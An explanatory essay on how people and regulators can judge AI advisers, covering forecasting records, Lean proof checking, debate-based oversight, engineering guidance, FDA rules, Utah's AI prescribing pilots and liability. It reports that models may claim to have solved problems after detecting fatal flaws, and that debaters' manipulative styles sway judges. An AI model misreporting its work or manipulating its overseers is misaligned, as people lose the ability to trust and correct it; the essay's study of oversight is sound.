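This model's performance at one hospital was a poor guide to its performance at another. In outside tests, its AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of this spread may come from how researchers scored the model. It updates its estimate throughout a hospital stay, and researchers who judge each stay by its highest estimate may count an alert as a success even if it came too late to be useful.

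After these poor results, Epic released a second version in November 2022 that learns from local patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reports AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. This is a large improvement, but performance still varied greatly between institutions, and staff still received many alerts, most of them false.

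A sepsis model with high discrimination can still produce mostly false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have it, and the alarm goes off for 80% of them and for 10% of the rest. Staff then get 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones. A hospital that knew only the AUROC would not expect this, since the AUROC does not depend on how common the disease is.

The multicentre study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients, and notes that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so. Local testing is about as easy for sepsis as for any condition in medicine, because sepsis usually becomes apparent within days and the evidence is in the hospital's own records. The same test would be far harder for an organisation that must wait years to see whether advice succeeds or fails.

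### Track records in forecasting

Forecasters can build a track record that anyone can verify. They state a probability for an event, and a scoring rule awards points based on that probability and whether the event happened. The share of correct forecasts means little by itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive on questions such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. A useful record therefore shows how rivals did on the same questions.

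The forecasting website Metaculus has made such comparisons since 2024. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and does the same for ten of the best bots, which can't see the professionals' answers. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the full series:

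| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, which is far too small a lead to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The teams may still differ in skill. In the spring, when they shared 99 questions, the data were compatible with anything from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. But a 20-point gap had almost vanished within about a year. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate contest, reached a similar conclusion in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

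These results apply to selected bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Someone who picked a bot without looking at the scores could easily have got a poor one, so the record is useful partly for identifying the good ones.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Good Judgment has a stake in the argument because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which the best human forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Skill at forecasting two months ahead therefore does not guarantee equal skill over a year, let alone over the life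 of a building.

### Advice whose outcome nobody observes

Advice is harder to score than a forecast because it changes what happens, and even a complete record of outcomes covers only the choices people made. If the manager keeps the old phosphate dose, the lead tests show how that dose performed but not how a higher one would have.

One partial solution is to ask the adviser for forecasts. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) observes that every decision rests on implicit forecasts. The waterworks adviser could have stated the probability that lead at the tap would stay within the legal limit for a year at the current dose. If it had given a probability of 95% for each of three towns and two of them had exceeded the limit, it would be very hard to blame bad luck, because a calibrated adviser would have less than a 1% chance of that result.

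That evidence should be gathered without exposing anyone to lead. Developers of forecasting bots can test them on past events by supplying only the information available at the time, according to the Hindustan Times article. A water authority could likewise collect the records of towns that changed their water source years ago, withhold the later lead tests, and ask the adviser to predict the results. The method fails if those results were in the model's training text, so obscure or unpublished cases are best.

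Some outcomes are never observed, such as how an untried policy would have worked or how a roof would have held up in a storm that never came. A forecasting record can't supply an error rate for advice about these outcomes. It may show that an adviser weighs evidence sensibly on other questions, which is a reason to prefer that adviser to one with no record.

### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can check the system's output directly, so the user doesn't need a track record or an observed outcome. Mathematicians can write a proof as code in the programming language Lean, and a small component called the kernel checks each step against basic rules of logic. The kernel works very differently from a language model, and programmers have written versions of it in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, according to Hindustan Times'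 *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

The same article describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than a person could read. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran it through Lean's checker and confirmed it a day after the announcement, so nobody had to trust Claude or understand the proof to know that it was valid.

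OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October. About 45% of them came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the language. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 more, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026). None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. Lean would have rejected the faulty step if someone had translated it faithfully.

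Faithful translation is the weak point, because the checker shows only that the proof matches the statement as coded. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A version that doesn't exclude zero is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but will never accept a proof of it. A mistranslation that turns a hard theorem into an easy one is more dangerous, because the proof will pass and a reader may believe that the hard theorem is settled.

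Some code also covers less than readers might assume. Of 290 results in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers concerns a conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A team at Cambridge found a different mismatch in OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The team's leader, Anders Hansen, thinks the code contains a correct solution that differs from the argument in the paper.

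The checker therefore reduces the expert's work, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. This is usually far easier than checking the proof, but not always. A recent formal proof of a classification theorem in algebra depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

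For most advice, nobody can write the formal statement to be proved. A program could check the arithmetic in the phosphate calculation and prove that the dose follows from the adviser's equations, but it could not prove that those equations include everything that dissolves lead from a pipe. A formal proof that "the present dose is safe" requires a definition of "safe" that already accounts for chloride.

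### Skill where no checker exists

How easily a task can be checked may also affect how skilled models become at it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They expect overall capabilities to keep improving quickly. But when they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

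Such a gap is plausible because reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and a checker can do that with little effort. The rejected papers are weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because they show only that some agents fell short on one kind of open-ended work. Showing a trend would require repeated tests, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run with newer models.

If they are right, evidence of competence is most plentiful in the fields where models are most competent. A manager who hears that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis would then be wrong to assume that it is equally good at advising on old pipes, and he would have no simple way to test that assumption.

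### Two advisers and a weaker judge

When no program can check an answer, a better procedure might still help a person who knows less than the adviser to judge it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Each model can improve its chance of winning by exposing the other's mistakes, and the hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Ordinary AI advice is closer to what researchers call consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions.

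A second model arguing that the waterworks must change its dose would have had a reason to look for whatever the first had left out. The manager would only have needed to notice that one model had raised chloride and the other had no good reply, even if he had known nothing about chloride beforehand. Goldman thought a novice could use this kind of evidence.

Earlier experiments gave some support to the idea. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges are less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Human consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

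In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Instead of a debate, some participants saw a single copy argue for one of the statements.

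| What people judged | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, with several people's votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single adviser did not help, while both gains from debate were statistically significant. However, the group in the second row would have gone from 41.3% to 50% by guessing at random, so about half of its improvement could come from weakening false beliefs without conveying any truth. The percentages imply that this group had about 90 people, too few to show that 57.6% is clearly better than chance. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and they improved from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Debate therefore probably does help people find the right answer, though only a little.

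A waterworks could not use a judge who is wrong on 35% to 45% of questions as its only safeguard. People's confidence after a debate was more useful. In a pooled sample where 61% of judgments were right, those made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they were only 28% of the total. A manager could call the engineer whenever his confidence was lower, but he would have to call about most questions and would still be wrong on a quarter of the rest.

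Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model would make debate much cheaper, but the results are mixed. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In another procedure, the advisers try to resolve their disagreements together. With AI judges, it was more accurate than debate in 10 of 12 comparisons in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), but that result does not show how well it would work with human judges.

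Debate also has weaknesses that better judges may not fix. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that manipulative styles of argument, such as needless jargon, moved people's verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The problem may grow as advisers get stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate did best, but all four worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Two copies of one model also have the same gaps in knowledge, so if chloride is one of them, the manager will only be choosing the better argument about acidity.

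A different approach gives the person a series of checks to carry out instead of a debate to judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. If these are at most 20% and 10%, a false claim gets through one check at most 30% of the time, and through three at most 2.7% of the time (0.3³). The calculation requires those limits to hold at every check, whatever happened at the earlier ones. Three checks of the adviser's arithmetic would not meet this condition, because none of them would catch the missing chloride. Someone must also measure both rates beforehand for each application, using cases with known answers.

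## Who answers for the advice, and what do rules and professions require?

The waterworks manager couldn't have checked either the consulting engineer's chemistry or the AI adviser's, but he would have had better grounds for trusting the engineer, because professions and courts do much of the judging that clients can't. Engineers and doctors must pass exams, work under supervision and stay within their field. Those who cause harm through carelessness may have to pay damages and can lose the right to practise. Regulators and professional bodies are now working out how much of this they can apply to AI advisers.

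### What a licence assumes

A licensing exam tests only a small sample of what a doctor or engineer needs to know. It works because someone who can answer those questions has usually learned a great deal that the exam left out. Passing is weaker evidence of that broader knowledge in a language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was far better at structural design than at mechanical design, a gap that would be surprising in a qualified engineer.

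Licensing also relies on practitioners recognising the cases they should refer to someone else. People are far from perfect at this, and models also have a poor record. In Yang and Wang's main test, models seldom reported when they could not solve a sound problem.

| Safeguard | Human expert | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Exam | Success usually implies wider knowledge | Success may not carry over to nearby kinds of case |
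| Limited scope | The expert has to respect the limit | Software can enforce it, once someone has set it |
| Supervised practice | A senior colleague watches the trainee for years | Reviewers can check every early case, but an update may change the system later |
| Duty to refer | The expert must recognise a case beyond their skill | The system may not recognise it, or may not report it |
| Liability and discipline | The expert can lose money and the right to practise | Only a company or a supervising person can bear the loss |

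Limited scope and supervised practice are the parts of professional licensing that transfer best to AI, because neither requires the system to know its own limits. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) ask in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* whether it is time to license clinical AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, but mostly for narrow tasks, whereas a language model can advise on almost anything.

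*U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how such a licence might work. Digital boards would handle complaints and could put a system on probation, demand changes to it or revoke its licence. Under a restricted licence, the supervising clinician and institution would be liable for harm. Developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy.

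Discipline would work differently for an AI model than for a person. Suspending a doctor protects that doctor's patients, but suspending a model would remove both its errors and its good advice from every clinic that uses it, all at once. A licence would also have to cover one version of the model or require new tests after each change.

Some supporters of AI medicine distrust the existing professions, which have an interest in keeping rivals out. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do, so that decisions rest on safety data rather than "professional turf wars". The worry is reasonable, but a supermajority requirement would also make it harder to pass restrictions that the safety data support.

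### Guidance for engineers

Engineering bodies have mostly kept licensing humans and treated AI as a tool. In July 2026 Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering associations, published *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* by Cortis, Edman and colleagues. The note describes the authority to sign off work as personal, so an engineer cannot delegate it to a system. It recommends that engineers approve only work they understand well enough to justify.

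The advice note recommends stricter checks for riskier uses. Text that AI has only tidied up needs a basic review. A competent engineer should check technical summaries and preliminary analysis against known data, calculations or standards. Anything that influences a design decision, a safety-critical part or a formal sign-off needs formal verification, traceable sources and independent review. The manager's question about phosphate would clearly belong in this last group.

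In its July 2025 guidance, Engineering New Zealand rules out sign-off by AI and reminds engineers that they remain liable. It compares AI to a junior colleague whose work needs review. That comparison may make engineers trust AI too much. A supervisor gradually learns what a junior can do, and most juniors will admit when they are stuck, but a model may report that it has solved a problem even after detecting the flaw that makes it impossible.

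The Institution of Structural Engineers recommends that a senior engineer review any design that AI produces. Many jurisdictions require "competent persons" to carry out design, and the Institution leaves open whether a firm that hands design to AI meets that requirement. Firms should tell clients what they use AI for. They should also keep AI tools from the most junior engineers until those engineers have shown that they understand the design process themselves. Without that understanding, a firm could eventually run out of senior engineers able to review designs.

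This guidance rests more on professional judgement than on experiments. The Engineers Europe note includes one case study, in which a mixed class of non-engineering undergraduates at Dublin City University used ChatGPT-4 in 2024 and discussed good and bad examples of AI use. The university reports that non-experts can at first find it hard to judge the quality of AI text, but that its limitations become more apparent with detailed reading and discussion. The account concerns prose and has no figures or comparison group, so it can't show that training would help an engineer find a missing load, let alone help the manager find missing chloride.

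If engineers follow the guidance, it largely prevents cases where neither the AI system nor its users can judge its competence, because someone who understands the work must approve it. But the guidance binds only people who regard themselves as engineers, so it doesn't help a manager who asks an AI adviser because he has no engineer.

### Where the FDA draws its line

American law exempts some medical software from regulation as a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress set four conditions for the exemption in 2016 and that the FDA revised its interpretation in January 2026. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. According to the training provider CITI Program, it must also use recognised kinds of medical information, support a clinician's decision instead of driving it, and let the clinician understand the reasons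 for its advice. Software that advises patients or their carers generally counts as a device.

The FDA treats the user's ability to check advice as a safeguard. This is sensible but limited, because a clinician may understand the reasons given for the advice and still miss what was left out.

The revision also relaxed one requirement. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will not enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the tool meets the other conditions. This spares doctors pointless alternatives. But an overconfident model could easily be wrong that only one option is appropriate, and the doctor would then see no second option that might have prompted a doubt.

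Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the revised guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. The agency issued the guidance without asking for public comment. Its summary, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), confirms that its device policies still apply to software intended for patients.

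### Prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah went further than decision support and began a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. A state programme lets officials waive certain rules for a limited test, including the rule that only licensed people may prescribe. Some experts think Doctronic has entered the FDA's jurisdiction, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), while the company considers its service part of medical practice, which states regulate. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

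The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the pilot's three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. The system may not start or change a treatment, or renew controlled substances, and it must pass complex or contradictory cases to a doctor.

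TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the rest. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious. Out of 100 requests, that works out as follows:

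| | Doctor accepted automatic renewal | Doctor wanted more |
|---|---|---|
| **System recommended renewal** | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| **System referred the case** | 8.7 | 19.3 |

Doctors thought that about 26 of the 100 requests needed more than an automatic renewal, and the system referred 19 of those (about three-quarters). So it had a limited ability to recognise cases it should not handle alone. A silent trial would be better evidence, because these doctors relied on information the system had gathered and could have missed whatever it failed to ask about. They also knew what it had recommended, and some may have agreed too readily.

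The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

A second dispute concerned the system's limited access to patients' medical information. It checks a national record of dispensed drugs, which does not show laboratory results or a recent diagnosis of kidney disease. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that such information matters most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It nevertheless recommends that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full records or see a doctor by video. Human prescribers also often renew drugs without a full record. By one estimate, 22.1% of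 adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a requirement could exclude many of the people who have the most to gain.

The memorandum's proposals on particular drugs are probably a better safeguard than relying on the model's reported confidence. The list of about 190 permitted drugs already excluded those that need routine laboratory monitoring, and the state proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, as well. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the system would have to ask about bleeding, new drugs that interact with them and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the request to a doctor. A rule like this works even if the model can't detect that a case is beyond its competence, provided that someone anticipated the danger and the patient answers correctly.

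Utah announced three more pilots in October, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor exercises, and Nolla Health will issue first-time prescriptions for acne after its software scores photographs of the patient's face. Nolla must reach 95% agreement with doctors and identify every patient who should not receive the drug before it can move to a phase with less oversight.

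HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. If regulators judge agreement on the first 100, a system whose true rate of agreement with doctors is only 90% has about a 6% chance of passing. The requirement to catch every patient who should not receive the drug is a much weaker test with so few patients. If there are 10 such patients among the 100, a system that misses one in ten still has about a 35% chance of catching them all (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

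Acne creams are a sensible first test for prescribing software because their usual side effects are mild and a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. But passing this test would be weak evidence that the same company's software could prescribe heart drugs.

### Disclosure in contracts

A client who knows that an expert used AI can ask what the AI did and who checked its work. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how the company will use their data and where they can complain. Patients must acknowledge this before continuing. Since August 2026, the European Union has required companies to tell users when they are interacting with an AI system, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

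A similar clause in a consulting contract would have helped in the Australian welfare review, where the first version of Deloitte's report did not mention AI. But it would not have been enough, because a minister who reads that AI "assisted with research" learns almost nothing about which findings to doubt. In Western Australia, Deloitte disclosed that it had used AI, and its report still contained invented references and wrong sums.

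A more useful clause would require the consultant to list each task that AI performed, who checked it and how, and the results of any accuracy test. It would also let the government audit a sample and recover its money if the checks were not done. Utah's agreement comes closer, because Doctronic must report monthly how often doctors agreed with the system and supply a random sample of its work.

### Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

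Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a system that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

People can know about a bias and still fail to resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in a legal analysis of how the Act treats automation bias, describe the provider's duty as enabling awareness. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had studied how to evaluate a model's output, yet wrong advice still misled them. A regulator could get much better evidence by planting known errors in routine work and counting how many the overseers stop. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines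 how to check whether oversight meets the law.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" that stays consistent throughout a system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. This is clearly better than having no figure, but the article does not explicitly require a separate figure for each kind of case or any measure of calibration. A provider could therefore truthfully declare high overall accuracy for an adviser that is weak on unfamiliar cases.

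Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

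A system already in use before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The same regulation also relaxed an existing duty, so companies now have to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

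These rules might not cover the waterworks adviser at all. Water supply is critical infrastructure, but the regulation's preamble ties a "safety function" to the provider's intended purpose and excludes systems meant solely to assist users. A general-purpose assistant would probably not count as high-risk just because a manager asked it about lead.

### Does a signature catch errors?

Nearly all these rules depend on a responsible human noticing when the advice is wrong. Critics object that requiring a signature can shift the blame without adding any knowledge. A reviewer who knows no more than the user and approves everything catches no errors but becomes answerable for them. A speaker quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

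Better systems may make human oversight harder. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites older research in which people trusted accurate machines more, and those who trusted a machine more were less likely to detect its failures. The post concludes that Article 14 does not seriously address this. That is a little harsh, since Article 14 names automation bias, but it does leave open how an overseer should stay alert for a rare error. But a more accurate system also makes fewer errors to miss, so users may still be safer overall.

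In Utah's acne pilot, every prescription will carry a clinician's name, although no person writes it. In the final phase, doctors may never look at up to 90% of the prescriptions. Checking a tenth of them is a reasonable way to estimate the error rate, but it will catch only about a tenth of the errors.

### What liability can add

Defenders of liability can reply that it works before any mistake occurs, by giving firms a reason to test a system and restrict its use. Suppose a company issues 100,000 prescription renewals a year, and one in 10,000 causes an injury worth $200,000. The ten injuries add up to $2 million of harm. If the company has to pay for all of it, a testing programme that costs $500,000 and prevents half the injuries saves it $1 million in damages. The company then has a financial reason to run the tests even if no doctor catches an error by reading a prescription.

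This incentive disappears if the company can avoid paying. Doctronic's terms of service declared that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. With a cap of $200, preventing five injuries would save the company $1,000, so the tests would not be worth their cost. Utah's May memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The state's agreement already preserved patients' legal remedies, but the health law scholar Michelle Mello found it unclear whether the agreement would hold Doctronic responsible for injuries, according to TechTarget.

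Liability also depends on people discovering that the advice harmed them. In the same example, the tests pay for themselves only if at least half of the injured patients recover their losses, and many would never connect a fall or a failing kidney with a prescription renewed months earlier. Liability gives even less incentive to test advice on a building whose flaw will appear only in an exceptional storm. It therefore works best where outcomes appear quickly and can be traced to the advice, which is also where a track record is easiest to build.

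A developer can test a model on thousands of cases, which a single doctor or engineer cannot do. If the law puts the whole loss on the person who signs off on the advice, the strongest incentive to prevent errors falls on someone who can refuse to use the system but has little power to improve it. The licensing proposal that Penn LDI describes would address this by making developers liable as human supervision decreases.

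Liability can also make a firm too cautious. A patient harmed by a wrong renewal may sue, but one who stops taking a needed drug after an unnecessary referral probably won't. Utah's memorandum cites an estimate linking failure to take prescribed medicines to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Refusing an appropriate renewal can therefore be dangerous, although the estimate doesn't show how many of those deaths easier renewals would prevent.

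Insurance could spread the losses and add a further check, since an insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to ask for test results and charge more for risky uses. The Cicero Institute's model bill would set insurance requirements, though their stated purpose is to give investors certainty. With a new kind of case, an insurer would find it as hard as everyone else to estimate the error rate, and it can't set a sound price without some idea of that rate.

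Incident reports could supply part of that information. Doctronic must report complaints and any harm it learns a renewal has caused. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Since doctors were approving every renewal, this record is better evidence of how the system performs with their review than of how it would perform without it.

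The Institution of Structural Engineers recommends that firms have a way to shut down unsafe tools, let staff report concerns about AI anonymously, and trace other projects that may contain the same error. Tracing is especially valuable with AI because one model can repeat a mistake for every client who asks a similar question. If a second town had found the missing chloride and reported it, the developer could have warned the manager before he switched to the river.
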